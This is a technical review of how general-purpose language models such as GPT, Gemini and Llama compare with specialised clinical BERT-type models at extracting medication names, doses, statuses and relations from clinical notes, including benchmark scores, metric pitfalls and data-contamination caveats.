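# General-purpose language models and specialised clinical models on medication records

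## Medication-record tasks and the specialised models built for them

Medication information extraction uses software to find in clinical text which medicines a patient takes, at what dose, how often and why. Hospitals need this information when they admit or discharge patients, and pharmacies need it when they turn prescriptions into label directions. Electronic health records keep part of it in tables, typically a drug's name, date, strength and quantity, and the rest in free text. In *Extracting Medication Changes in Clinical Narratives using Pre-trained Language Models*, Ramachandran, Lybarger and colleagues (2022) point out that clinical notes can also record non-prescription medicines, whether patients take what they were prescribed, and why a medication was changed.

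Early software for these tasks used hand-written rules, or statistical models that learned from hand-labelled notes using features their designers chose. Neural networks trained on labelled notes came next. By 2022 the strongest systems relied on specialised clinical models such as BioClinicalBERT and GatorTron. These are fairly small language models that researchers pre-train on clinical or biomedical text and then usually fine-tune (train further) on hand-labelled notes. Hospitals and companies now also use general-purpose models, the large generative systems of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, which learn from broad text and were not built for medicine. Medically tuned generative models such as OpenBioLLM and MedGemma fall between the two groups because they get extra training on medical text. Whether a general model can replace a specialised one depends on the task and on which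 general model is used. Most published comparisons test models well behind those on sale in December 2026, so a score is of very little use without a model name and a date.

### What the software has to return

A clinic note might read, "Continues apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation; aspirin stopped in March." Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes clots more likely. Software has to do four separate tasks to interpret this line, which a doctor can understand at a glance.

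| Task | Correct output for the line |
|---|---|
| Entity extraction | apixaban (drug), 5 mg (strength), twice daily (frequency), atrial fibrillation (reason), aspirin (drug) |
| Relation extraction | 5 mg, twice daily and atrial fibrillation all belong to apixaban; nothing belongs to aspirin |
| Medication status | apixaban: taking; aspirin: stopped |
| Normalisation | a standard code for apixaban and another for aspirin |

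Entity extraction finds the words that name a drug, dose, frequency or similar item and labels each with its type. Relation extraction then links each item to its drug, which is harder than it looks because the nearest drug is not always the right one. In a note where "atrial fibrillation" is next to "aspirin" but five words away from "apixaban", a rule that attached each item to the nearest drug would record aspirin, instead of apixaban, as the treatment for atrial fibrillation.

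Medication status is whether the patient takes the drug, has stopped it, has had it changed, or has only discussed it. Researchers categorise it differently. *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models* uses three categories (taking, not taking, unknown), while the medication-change dataset that Ramachandran and colleagues used also covers who made a change and when.

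Normalisation maps a drug name as written to a standard code, usually in RxNorm, the US drug vocabulary, so that a computer can recognise the misspelling "apixiban" as apixaban. The n2c2 challenges, a series of public competitions in processing clinical text, included a normalisation task in 2019 that mapped names to RxNorm and SNOMED CT, a broader clinical vocabulary, according to *Multi-head CRF classifier for biomedical multi-class named entity recognition*. Medication reconciliation, in which staff establish what a patient takes and compare it with the hospital's orders, needs all four outputs to be right.

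### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score extraction against human labels on the same notes. Precision (P) is the share of reported items that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of true items that the software found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a system returns four items from the line above: "apixaban" and "aspirin" as drugs, "5 mg" as a strength and "daily" as a frequency. It has missed the reason and shortened "twice daily" to "daily". Strict match requires the right type and the exact span of words, so three of the four reported items are correct and precision is 0.75. The line contains five true items, so recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Lenient match accepts any overlapping span of the right type, so "daily" also counts, and precision rises to 1.00, recall to 0.80 and F1 to 0.89. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu,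 Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reports both, under the names exact and relaxed.

So the same output scores 0.67 or 0.89, and the higher score gives full credit for a frequency that would halve the patient's daily dose of an anticoagulant. Strict match has the opposite problem, because it rejects "apixaban tablets" if the annotators marked only "apixaban", a difference that wouldn't affect the patient.

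Averaged scores can also mislead. A micro average, as defined in *Extracting Adverse Drug Events from Clinical Notes* (Mahendran and McInnes, 2021), pools every hit, miss and false alarm, so common categories dominate. A macro average is the plain mean of the categories' separate scores. *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, July 2026) describes several models fine-tuned to judge whether each drug mention in a note had an adverse drug event attached. The World Health Organization defines an adverse drug event as "an injury resulting from medical intervention related to a drug" (wording from *An ensemble of neural models for nested adverse drug events*). BioClinicalBERT reached a micro F1 of 0.965 but a macro F1 of 0.822. Only 606 of the 10,575 drug mentions in the test notes had such an event, so a program that always answered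 "no" would get a micro F1 of about 0.94 without detecting any of them.

### How a BERT-type model labels a note

Most specialised clinical models share a design that came from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. They picked 15% of the word pieces, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This stage needed no human labels. For each practical task, they then added one output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

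For entity extraction, the output layer labels every word piece B for the beginning of an item, I for inside one, or O for outside. In the example line, "apixaban" should get B-Drug, "5" B-Strength, "mg" I-Strength, "twice" B-Frequency and "daily" I-Frequency, while "for", "stopped" and "March" should all get O. Context from both sides of a word matters. A bare "5", for example, could be a strength, a number of tablets or a number of days, depending on the word after it.

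Linking the items takes a second step. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method: list candidate pairs of items, then train a classifier to label each pair as linked or not. The example has two drugs and three other items. Pairing each drug with each of the other items gives six candidate pairs, of which three are actual links.

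A model like this can only label words in the note. It may overlook apixaban or label "March" as a drug, but it cannot return a drug that isn't in the note. However, standard BERT models typically take at most 512 word pieces at a time, as Wu and colleagues explain, and clinical notes often run longer, so the software has to split them. A split between sentences can separate a drug from the reason for prescribing it. Christopoulou, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Adverse drug events and medication relation extraction in electronic health records*, found that about 7% of the links in their training notes crossed a sentence boundary. The share was under 1% for links between a drug and its strength, and 30% for links between a drug and its reason.

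### Why researchers thought clinical text needed its own model

In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) argued that the language of clinical notes differs from that of both general text and biomedical papers. They trained BERT further on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a research database from the intensive care unit of a single US institution. The whole procedure took 17 to 18 days on one graphics card. They also compared which words were similar in each model. In BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, "wave" and "sight" were close to "discharge", whereas the neighbours in the clinical model all made sense in a hospital.

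Clinical pre-training improved F1 on some tasks, but by less than the argument for it might suggest. On a 2010 set of notes labelled for problems, tests and treatments, plain BERT reached a strict F1 of 0.835 and the best clinical version 0.878. BioBERT, which was not trained on clinical notes, reached 0.865. On a 2012 set, BioBERT and the best clinical versions tied at 0.789. Clinical pre-training did not help models find names and other identifying details in notes. On the 2006 set, Clinical BERT scored 0.915 and plain BERT 0.939. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute this to MIMIC-III, in which placeholders replace names, so clinical pre-training included hardly any sentences with realistic names.

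The specialised models also needed hand-labelled notes. The output layer must be trained before it can be used, and a layer trained for one set of types does not work for another, so every new task meant paying people to label text again. Pre-training on more notes did not remove that cost. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A large language model for electronic health records*, built GatorTron from more than 90 billion words, over 82 billion of them from the notes of the University of Florida's health system. Its largest version has 8.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 110 million for ClinicalBERT, and took about six days to train on 992 processors.

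### What changes when the model writes its answer

A generative model receives an instruction together with the note and, instead of labelling words, writes a reply piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. In examples from Peng and colleagues, one instruction asks the model to extract all the medical problems from a note, and another asks whether the frequency "daily" belongs to metformin. One model can therefore attempt all four tasks without a new output layer. The prompt may include no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). Neither approach requires further training, which is most of the appeal for a hospital with no budget for labelling.

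But nothing restricts the reply to the words in the note. The model can omit a drug that the note lists or add one that it doesn't. An addition that the record does not support is called a hallucination. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) covers both failures in summaries of discharge reports, along with statements that contradict the source. In one case, Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, gave the patient's age as 45 when the report contained no age.

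Omission seems to be a more common failure than hallucination. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (April 2026) tested generative models on listing a patient's medicines from records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Average precision was higher than average recall for every combination of model and data layout. The paper also cites a manual check of 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.

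Fabrications can be hard to spot, though. *RxScribe Bench* (September 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, on Indian outpatient prescriptions, and none came close to zero fabrications about medicines. Most of these concerned the generic name, which the prescription does not print and the model had to infer. A wrong active ingredient on an otherwise real row was more common than a wholly invented drug. This is arguably worse for the person checking, who can strike out a drug that is not on the page but will miss a plausible wrong ingredient beside a genuine brand name unless they know the brand.

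### The 2018 n2c2 task

The medication track of the 2018 n2c2 challenge became a standard test for specialised models. It uses 505 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, 303 for training and 202 for testing. Annotators marked nine types of entity: drug, strength, dosage, form, route, frequency, duration, reason and adverse drug event. Each of the eight relation types links a drug to one of the other entity types. The dataset contains 83,869 entities and 59,810 relations, spread very unevenly across the types. Mahendran and McInnes count 4,374 links between a form and a drug in the test notes, but only 733 between an adverse event and a drug.

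The scheme has no label for a medicine's standard code or its status. A system could get a perfect score on the apixaban line and still leave aspirin looking like a current medicine.

| System | Entities, F1 | Relations with entities supplied, F1 | End-to-end, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest drug to the left, a rule (Mahendran and McInnes) | – | 0.86 | – |
| General BERT (Mahendran and McInnes) | – | 0.94 | – |
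| Clinical BERT (Mahendran and McInnes) | – | 0.94 | – |
| BioBERT (Yang and colleagues) | 0.878 | 0.956 | – |
| ClinicalBERT (Yang and colleagues) | 0.871 | 0.954 | – |
| GatorTron, largest (Yang and colleagues) | 0.900 | 0.963 | – |
| Challenge entry, third place (Christopoulou and colleagues) | – | 0.947 | 0.877 |

Clinical pre-training improved results very little on these tasks. ClinicalBERT scored slightly below BioBERT on both tasks, and general BERT matched it on relations. GatorTron scored about three points higher than ClinicalBERT on entities, with about eighty times as many parameters. Even these small differences may overstate the benefit of clinical pre-training, because the test summaries come from MIMIC-III, which also supplied pre-training text for both ClinicalBERT and GatorTron. Alsentzer and colleagues did not filter benchmark notes out of ClinicalBERT's pre-training data,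 so the model had very likely seen the wording of the test notes, if not the labels. They expected the effect to be negligible.

The crude rule beat Mahendran and McInnes's BioBERT on strength, form and frequency, with F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.98, because these items nearly always follow their drug in a prescription. It scored only 0.41 on reasons and 0.43 on adverse events. The BERT models scored 0.97 on both, but that figure is somewhat suspect. An earlier BERT system by Wei and colleagues reached only about 0.76 and 0.80 on the same two relations, and Mahendran and McInnes acknowledge that their own models did badly on unrelated pairs, which were scarce in their data.

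### Supplied entities and end-to-end scores

Relation scores in the table are higher than entity scores, although relation extraction is the harder task, because the testers gave the relation models the correct drugs, strengths and reasons, as marked by the annotators. The models only had to identify which belonged together. Hospitals do not have such annotations, so software used there would also have to find these items in the records.

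End-to-end extraction starts from the raw note. If the system misses "apixaban" in the example line, it loses one of the five entities but all three relations, because the strength, frequency and reason have no drug to link to. A false entity can also lead to false relations.

Christopoulou and colleagues entered both versions of the task. With entities supplied, their system had a precision of 0.946 and a recall of 0.948, missing about one link in twenty. End-to-end, precision fell to 0.926 and recall to 0.832, so the system missed about one link in six, even though they had chosen an entity finder that favoured recall. The gap was smaller for Ramachandran and colleagues, whose score on medication changes, where only drug names have to be found first, fell from 0.827 to 0.803.

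A general-purpose model with an end-to-end F1 of 0.88 is not necessarily worse than a specialised model with a relation score of 0.95 on supplied entities, because the end-to-end score also counts errors in finding the entities. Papers do not always say clearly which of the two scores they report.

### From a good score per item to a correct list

A clinician uses the whole medication list, and one wrong entry can be enough to do harm. Suppose a patient takes ten drugs and the list has five fields for each: name, dose, route, frequency and reason. If software gets each of the fifty fields right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, only about 60% of lists will be fully correct (0.99^50). At 95% accuracy per field, that falls to about 8%. For 95% of lists to be fully correct, accuracy per field would have to be about 99.9%.

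Independence is the weak assumption here. Real errors cluster, since a system that overlooks a drug loses all five of its fields together. In the extreme case where a drug's fields are always all right or all wrong, 99% accuracy gives 0.99 to the tenth power, and about 90% of lists are correct. The truth for any real system presumably lies somewhere between 60% and 90%, which is a wide range, and an average score per field does nothing to narrow it. (Nor can one simply put an F1 into the formula, because F1 is not an accuracy and a strict F1 also counts harmless differences in wording.)

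What the errors are matters as much as how many there are. On the apixaban line they could be any of these:

- Omission: apixaban is missing from the list, and the patient may go without protection against a stroke.
- Invented drug: the list includes warfarin, another anticoagulant, which the note never mentions.
- Wrong link: the 5 mg goes to aspirin, or the atrial fibrillation does.
- Wrong status: aspirin appears as current, and a doctor who trusts the list restarts it alongside apixaban, which raises the risk of bleeding.
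- Wrong code: the name on the screen is right but the code behind it belongs to another drug, so an automatic interaction check runs on the wrong medicine.

The n2c2 scores count omissions, inventions and wrong links, but not wrong statuses or wrong codes. F1 does not weight errors by harm, so missing a vitamin D tablet lowers recall as much as missing apixaban. Two systems can therefore have identical scores even if one tends to miss supplements and the other anticoagulants. Someone who knows the drugs would have to read through the errors to tell the systems apart.

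## Prompting a general model that has had no clinical training

In early 2022, there was little reason to expect a general-purpose model to do well on clinical notes. Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues (2026) recount in *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* that Jimenez Gutierrez and colleagues had just compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with BERT-sized models on biomedical text, using 100 labelled examples per task. The small models, fine-tuned on those examples, beat GPT-3 on every dataset. With 250 or 500 examples, the small models improved further but GPT-3 did not.

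Later that year, Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues argued the opposite in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (2022). They used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. It had no special clinical training, and they gave it one worked example or none.

### From a free-text reply to a list

In one of their tasks, medication status, the model had to list every drug in a snippet of a note and mark each one as active, discontinued or neither. "Neither" covered allergies and drugs that a doctor was only considering.

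In one snippet, a doctor keeps a patient on a home dose of Kadian (a long-acting morphine), writes "DC the continuous Dilaudid" (stop the drip of another opioid) and continues Levaquin, an antibiotic. The doctor also writes that a urinary catheter "has been DC'd". Without a worked example, GPT-3 correctly returned Kadian as active, Dilaudid as discontinued and Levaquin as active, and left out the catheter.

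Before a database can use a reply like this, a program that Agrawal and colleagues call a resolver must convert it into fixed fields. Without a worked example, the format of the replies varied. Some put the status in brackets after the drug, some put it after a colon, and a few grouped the drugs under status headings. The resolver for these replies took 32 lines of code to split each reply into entries, separate names from statuses, remove doses and routes, and delete any word not in the note. The last step is a simple guard against invented drugs, but it can't catch a wrong status for a drug that is in the note.

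Adding one worked example to the prompt made the reply format predictable. The resolver then needed only eight lines of code to split the reply at its bullets and read the status from the brackets, so most of the engineering moved from code into the prompt.

### Status scores

The agreements covering MIMIC-III and the n2c2 notes did not allow researchers to send the data to OpenAI's servers, so Agrawal and colleagues used a public collection of snippets from four hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota. Two members of the team labelled 105 snippets for each medication task, first separately and then together to settle their differences. The status set has 340 drug-status pairs. Only about 5% of the collection described a change of treatment, so the team searched for terms such as "switch" and "side effect" to find more, which made the set's text harder than average. They also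 excluded snippets that were only medication lists.

With one worked example, GPT-3 found drug names with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.90, counting only exact matches. Without an example, the figures were 0.83 and 0.87. Its accuracy on medication status was 0.89 with an example and 0.85 without.

The status figures cover only the 241 drugs that every GPT-3 variant found, so they aren't end-to-end scores. If the 0.89 held for every drug the model found, the model would find and correctly classify about 80% of all drugs (0.90 × 0.89). The true figure may well be lower, since the drugs that some variants missed were probably also harder to classify.

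The worked example raised accuracy but lowered macro F1 from 0.69 to 0.62, because some examples contained no drug marked "neither" and the model rarely used that label after seeing one of them. The model then tends to label a drug the patient is allergic to as active or discontinued, and either would be a bad entry in a medication record. Examples that included all three statuses raised macro F1 to 0.71. It mattered less whether the answers in the example were right. When the statuses were shuffled, macro F1 was 0.66 and accuracy did not change.

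An earlier version of the prompt led to a more worrying error. The team first asked for active and discontinued drugs in two separate prompts, each ending with "if any". When a snippet had two active drugs and no discontinued ones, the model tended to list one or more of the active drugs as discontinued. A hospital using this approach could have ended up with current medicines on its list of discontinued ones. The team fixed this by asking for all drugs and their statuses together.

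### Attribute scores and the baselines

In the other medication task, the models had to extract each drug's dosage, route, frequency, reason and duration. The 105 snippets for this task contain 313 drugs and 533 attributes. The comparison model was PubMedBERT, a BERT-type model pre-trained on biomedical abstracts and articles. The table gives F1 scores for finding each whole phrase, and for both finding it and linking it to the right drug.

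| Item | Finding: GPT-3 | Finding: PubMedBERT | With linking: GPT-3 | With linking: PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | 0.75 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Dosage | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Route | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Frequency | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Reason | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Duration | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

GPT-3 did better on dosage and frequency, and neither system did well on reasons or durations. Agrawal and colleagues cite estimates that even human annotators agree on reasons and durations with an F1 of only 0.2 to 0.5, because the phrases are long and it isn't obvious where they start and end.

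None of the baselines was a specialised clinical model with a full training set for the task. PubMedBERT came closest, but the team fine-tuned it on just ten notes from a 2009 challenge, with 154 drug mentions, and tested it on the Minnesota snippets. By comparison, the 2018 n2c2 task supplies 303 training notes. For frequency, PubMedBERT scored 0.76 word by word but only 0.41 on whole phrases, so it often found the right words but got the boundaries wrong. More labelled notes would probably have fixed many of these errors.

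The other two baselines were even weaker tests. The baseline for drug names was ScispaCy, an off-the-shelf software library that matches text to medical vocabularies. Its precision was 0.67 and its recall was 0.73. The baseline for status was T-Few, a method for fine-tuning a general model on very little data. With only 20 labelled snippets, T-Few reached an accuracy of 0.86, three points below GPT-3's best, although its macro F1 was only 0.57 and it was given each drug's location in the text.

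The study showed that a general model given one example could match or beat a small model trained on ten notes from elsewhere. This is the relevant comparison for a hospital with no labelled notes, and the result was impressive for 2022. The result doesn't show whether a hospital with several hundred labelled notes should stop using its trained model.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

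*An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini and Meta's LLaMA-2 on the same two sets of snippets. It compared a plain instruction with alternatives including a fill-in-the-blank sentence, explicit rules, a request for step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote across prompts, and two worked examples. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for each model.

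| System | Status | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Gemini | 0.51–0.67 | 0.68–0.88 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.42–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| ScispaCy | 0.52 | 0.70 |

For status, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. GPT-3.5 did better with its worst prompt than either of the other two models did with its best. GPT-3.5's best and worst prompts were four points apart, or about 14 drugs out of 340, while LLaMA-2's were 22 points apart.

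The plain instruction gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini their best status scores. With two worked examples, all three models scored lower than they did with the plain instruction. The paper's text lists status among the tasks where examples consistently helped, but its figures show the reverse. Examples can help a great deal on other tasks. Aidynkyzy and colleagues cite a 2023 test on relations between problems, tests and treatments, in which five examples with reasoning raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.68 to 0.84 and GPT-4's from 0.88 to 0.92.

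The attribute scores are harder to believe. An accuracy of 0.96 on a set that includes reasons and durations is well above the agreement between human annotators, so the scoring was presumably much more forgiving than in 2022. With the sample prompt for this task, the model also has to give a drug's "recommended dosage", which it could do from general knowledge without reading the note. That answer would be wrong for a patient on an unusual dose, for whom the record matters most. The only medication baseline was again ScispaCy, so the results don't show how the model compares with trained clinical models.

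### GPT-4 on the n2c2 relations

In *Document-level Clinical Entity and Relation Extraction via Knowledge Base-Guided Generation*, Bhattarai, Oh and colleagues (2024) also tried general models on the n2c2 discharge summaries. They asked GPT-4 to list drugs together with one type of attribute at a time, such as every drug and its dosage. GPT-4 reached an average F1 of 0.76, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.73.

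They then used MetaMap, an older program that matches text to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies), to find possible drug names in each text, and added these to the prompt. GPT-4's F1 rose to 0.80, with gains in both precision and recall. A more popular method, in which software retrieves the UMLS entries most similar to the prompt, left GPT-4's F1 at 0.76.

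One sample shows where the gain came from. Without the list, the output had eight drugs with their strengths. With it, the output also had Plavix 75 mg, Cipro 250 mg and "ASA" 325. Plavix prevents clots, so missing it could be serious. ASA is aspirin, which was already in the output at 81 mg. The longer output is more complete, but it lists aspirin twice at different strengths, and someone still has to work out whether the patient takes both.

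GPT-4's 0.80 can't be compared with the scores of about 0.95 for trained models on the same challenge, because GPT-4 had to find the entities itself, while those models were given them. *RelCAT* (Agarwal, Dinu and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.977 for an ordinary BERT model fine-tuned on the n2c2 relations, also with the entities supplied. (That figure can't be a plain mean over the eight relation types, because the paper gives 0.86 for adverse events and 0.93 for durations, and even with perfect scores on the other six the mean would be 0.974.)

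The closest result from a trained system is the end-to-end F1 of 0.877 from Christopoulou and colleagues, described above. Even this comparison is not fair, because their score comes from the 202 test notes, whereas Bhattarai and colleagues used 303 notes, the size of the training set, and did not state whether they required exact spans. GPT-4 in 2024 probably performed worse than the trained systems on this task, but the size of the gap can't be determined from these scores.

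Aidynkyzy and colleagues tested both kinds of system on the same data. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a micro F1 of 0.906 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.918, both higher than BERT-type models fine-tuned on 1,500 samples. The data covered relations between problems, tests and treatments, but not doses or frequencies. The general models also relied on labelled data, because a retrieval model trained on labelled relations chose similar examples to put in each prompt. A hospital would therefore have to pay for much the same annotation with either approach.

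### Drug names are easier than doses in patients' own words

*Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) compared nine general models on posts from Reddit and WebMD about psychiatric drugs, using physicians' labels as the standard. F1 ranged from 0.893 to 0.969 for drug names and from 0.523 to 0.751 for dosages. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest on names and Claude Sonnet 4 on dosages. Every model's F1 was at least 0.18 lower for dosages than for names.

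Yu and colleagues attribute this to the many ways patients describe doses. Someone might write that they "went up to one and a half of the 50s", which means 75 mg only to a reader who knows that the tablets are 50 mg each. Clinicians mostly write "75 mg daily". In the 2022 Minnesota snippets, GPT-3 scored higher on dosages than on drug names, so the gap seems to come from the text as much as from the models. The gap matters for any system that reads patients' messages or intake forms, because a list with the right drugs looks complete even if a quarter of the doses are wrong.

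Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5-mini scored 0.671 on dosages, below the older GPT-4o-mini at 0.717, and GPT-5-nano came last on both names and dosages. These are mostly small, cheap models, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest systems on sale in 2026 would perform. Yu and colleagues tested no specialised model. They also asked the models whether the patient was still taking each drug, but the comparison includes no score for those answers.

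### Doctors check a 2026 extraction from hospital notes

The largest recent use of a general model on hospital medication lists is *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, November 2026), which turned 300,720 discharge summaries into tables. Ordinary code first split each summary into sections. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small general model, then filled in a fixed form for each drug, with fields for name, strength, dose, route and frequency. The team constrained the output to this form and had the software retry when a reply broke the form's rules, instead of writing a resolver to interpret unconstrained replies. Processing the two medication sections cost 1,068 euros for about 561,000 lists, or roughly a fifth of a cent each.

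Three doctors compared the output with the source text for 171 admissions per section, and two of them independently reviewed 50 of those. Each item in the table below is one drug entry. The error counts come from 2,047 judgments on admission lists and 2,281 on discharge lists.

| Result | Medications on admission | Discharge medications |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Lists with no error | 95.4% | 84.8% |
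| Items judged ambiguous and excluded | 19.0% | 24.2% |
| Omissions | 11 | 21 |
| Wrong attributes | 5 | 13 |
| Altered meanings | 0 | 4 |
| Fabrications | 1 | 7 |

About one discharge list in seven had an error, even though 97.2% of items were correct. The doctors gave a clear verdict on roughly eight items per list. If errors were independent, about 80% of lists would be error-free at that accuracy. The actual figure was 84.8%, which suggests that errors cluster somewhat.

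Some of the errors could hurt a patient. The model turned a single dose of furosemide, a diuretic, into a daily one. It also omitted sliding-scale insulin, whose dose depends on the patient's blood sugar, from an admission list.

The excluded items make the headline figures less certain. Counting every ambiguous item as wrong would cut accuracy to roughly 80% for admission lists and 74% for discharge lists. That would be too harsh, because for many of these items the note gave no strength, and one doctor routinely marked such entries as ambiguous while others approved them. But a hospital can't exclude a fifth of its medication entries, because it still has to decide what the patient takes.

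The sections were also fairly easy to process because they consist largely of lists. Systems in the 2009 challenge did far better on lists than on narrative text, so Agrawal and colleagues deliberately cut down on lists in their attribute set. Schwethelm and colleagues left as free text the narrative of the hospital stay, where a doctor would often explain why a drug was stopped. They did not systematically compare their output with that of specialised medical models.

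### Restricted notes and public test data

Specialised models had years of published results on MIMIC and n2c2 notes, but in 2022 data agreements prevented researchers from sending those notes to the companies that ran the strongest general models. The two kinds of system were therefore tested on different text. Agrawal and colleagues partly worked around this in their abbreviation experiment by using GPT-3's answers on public snippets to train a small model that could run on MIMIC notes locally.

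Researchers could later also use private cloud services. Bhattarai and colleagues accessed GPT-4 through their university's Microsoft account, with an exemption from human review of the data. Schwethelm and colleagues used Google's cloud under terms that barred Google from keeping the notes. They had considered running models on their own machines but judged the hardware requirements infeasible at that scale.

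The public snippets have a different weakness. The Minnesota collection is freely available online, so GPT-3 could have been trained on the text before 2022, although not on the medication labels, which were new. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this only with abbreviations, where GPT-3 correctly expanded 47 of 50 that the original collection had not labelled. That result is reassuring for abbreviations, but it doesn't show whether earlier exposure to the text affected the results for drug statuses or doses.

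The problem is worse for later models, because the team then published the medication labels online too. GPT-3.5, Gemini and LLaMA-2 could have seen both the snippets and the answers before the 2024 comparison of prompts, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies* acknowledges that this might explain the high accuracy it reports. Specialised models have a milder form of this problem, as with ClinicalBERT and the n2c2 test notes. The 2026 check by doctors is less exposed, because they judged new output directly against the notes and MIMIC had no structured list of discharge medicines for a model to have memorised.

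## Llama and clinical BERT trained on the same notes

Hu and colleagues trained general and specialised models on the same labelled notes and scored them on the same test notes, which avoided the mismatch in test data. They posted the study in November 2024, and the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* published it in 2026. Their general models were Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024.

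### Notes from four sources

The 1,588 notes came from UT Physicians (a medical group in Texas), MTSamples (a public collection of sample medical transcripts), MIMIC-III and the 2010 i2b2 challenge, part of the series later renamed n2c2. No i2b2 notes were used in training, so that set tests how well the models perform on records from an unfamiliar source.

| Source | Training notes | Test notes | Drugs in test notes | Dates or times linked to a drug |
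|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 50 | 568 | 728 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 50 | 466 | 14 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 25 | 1,021 | 69 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 50 | 681 | 60 |

The sources record medicines very differently. The UT Physicians notes have more than one date per drug, while the i2b2 notes have fewer than one date for every ten drugs. Since over 90% of the training notes came from UT Physicians, the models mostly learned from a layout that the other sources did not share.

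Annotators marked four main types of entity: problems, tests, drugs and other treatments. A drug could have eight modifiers: strength, dosage, form, frequency, route, duration, negation and a date or time. Annotators did not link a drug to the reason for it, so on the apixaban line, a perfect system would label atrial fibrillation as a problem but not connect it to apixaban.

### How the models learned the task

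Llama processed the notes one sentence at a time, in two steps. It first copied the sentence with HTML tags around each entity, such as a drug tag around "Ortho Micronor" in "Ortho Micronor 0.35 MG". In the second step, the prompt gave it the sentence with the drug already tagged, and it marked "0.35 MG" as the drug's strength. The relation scores therefore don't reflect mistakes made in the first step. Llama also could not link a drug to a dose in the next sentence, because it saw only one sentence at a time, although it can read much longer text.

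To make training affordable, Hu and colleagues compressed Llama's parameters to four bits each, froze them, and trained a small set of added parameters. For the specialised side they fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT on entities and BiomedBERT, a newer name for PubMedBERT, on relations, because each had done best in preliminary tests. (The first version of the preprint by Hu and colleagues names BiomedBERT for both tasks and has identical scores, so it isn't certain which model produced the entity results.)

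### Familiar and unfamiliar notes

These are exact-match F1 scores after training on all 1,413 training notes together. The 8B and 70B models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Task and model | UT Physicians | MTSamples | MIMIC-III | i2b2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities: Llama 3 70B | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Entities: Llama 3 8B | 0.929 | 0.869 | 0.843 | 0.852 |
| Entities: BERT | 0.921 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
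| Relations: Llama 3 70B | 0.937 | 0.795 | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Relations: Llama 3 8B | 0.936 | 0.787 | 0.859 | 0.739 |
| Relations: BERT | 0.898 | 0.670 | 0.808 | 0.703 |

When there were plenty of training notes from the same source, Llama and BERT found entities about equally well. The larger Llama found about 78 more of the 6,494 entities in the UT Physicians test notes than BERT did, or one or two more per note. On notes from a source not used in training, its lead grew to seven points for entities and four for relations.

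"Unseen" is not quite accurate, because the training set included a few i2b2 notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the test hospital that MIMIC-III comes from. Any benefit to BERT was small.

Hu and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on just the 25 MIMIC-III notes, and the results suggest why Llama did better. BERT scored 0.783 on i2b2 entities, and adding the other 1,388 notes raised this by only 1.5 points. Llama scored 0.793 and gained at least five points from the same additional notes, though the supplement is inconsistent about which Llama this was. On MIMIC-III's own test notes, BERT's entity score was slightly lower with the extra notes (0.810) than without them (0.818). Llama seems to have learned something from one institution's labels that it could use at another, while BERT learned much less.

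In *Pub2FedIE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same four sources to test whether hospitals could share this benefit without sharing notes. Three simulated hospitals each trained a copy of Llama 3.1 or Qwen3.5, and a server merged the changes. Starting from a model already trained on public biomedical labels raised entity F1 on the i2b2 notes by about 15 points when each hospital did only 30 steps of training. On the three hospitals' own test notes, the gain started at a similar size but shrank to about one point after 480 steps. Compared with each site's own model at 60 steps, the merged Llama scored 11 points higher on MIMIC-III but 1.5 points lower on UT Physicians. Cao and colleagues did not report a BERT baseline for this method.

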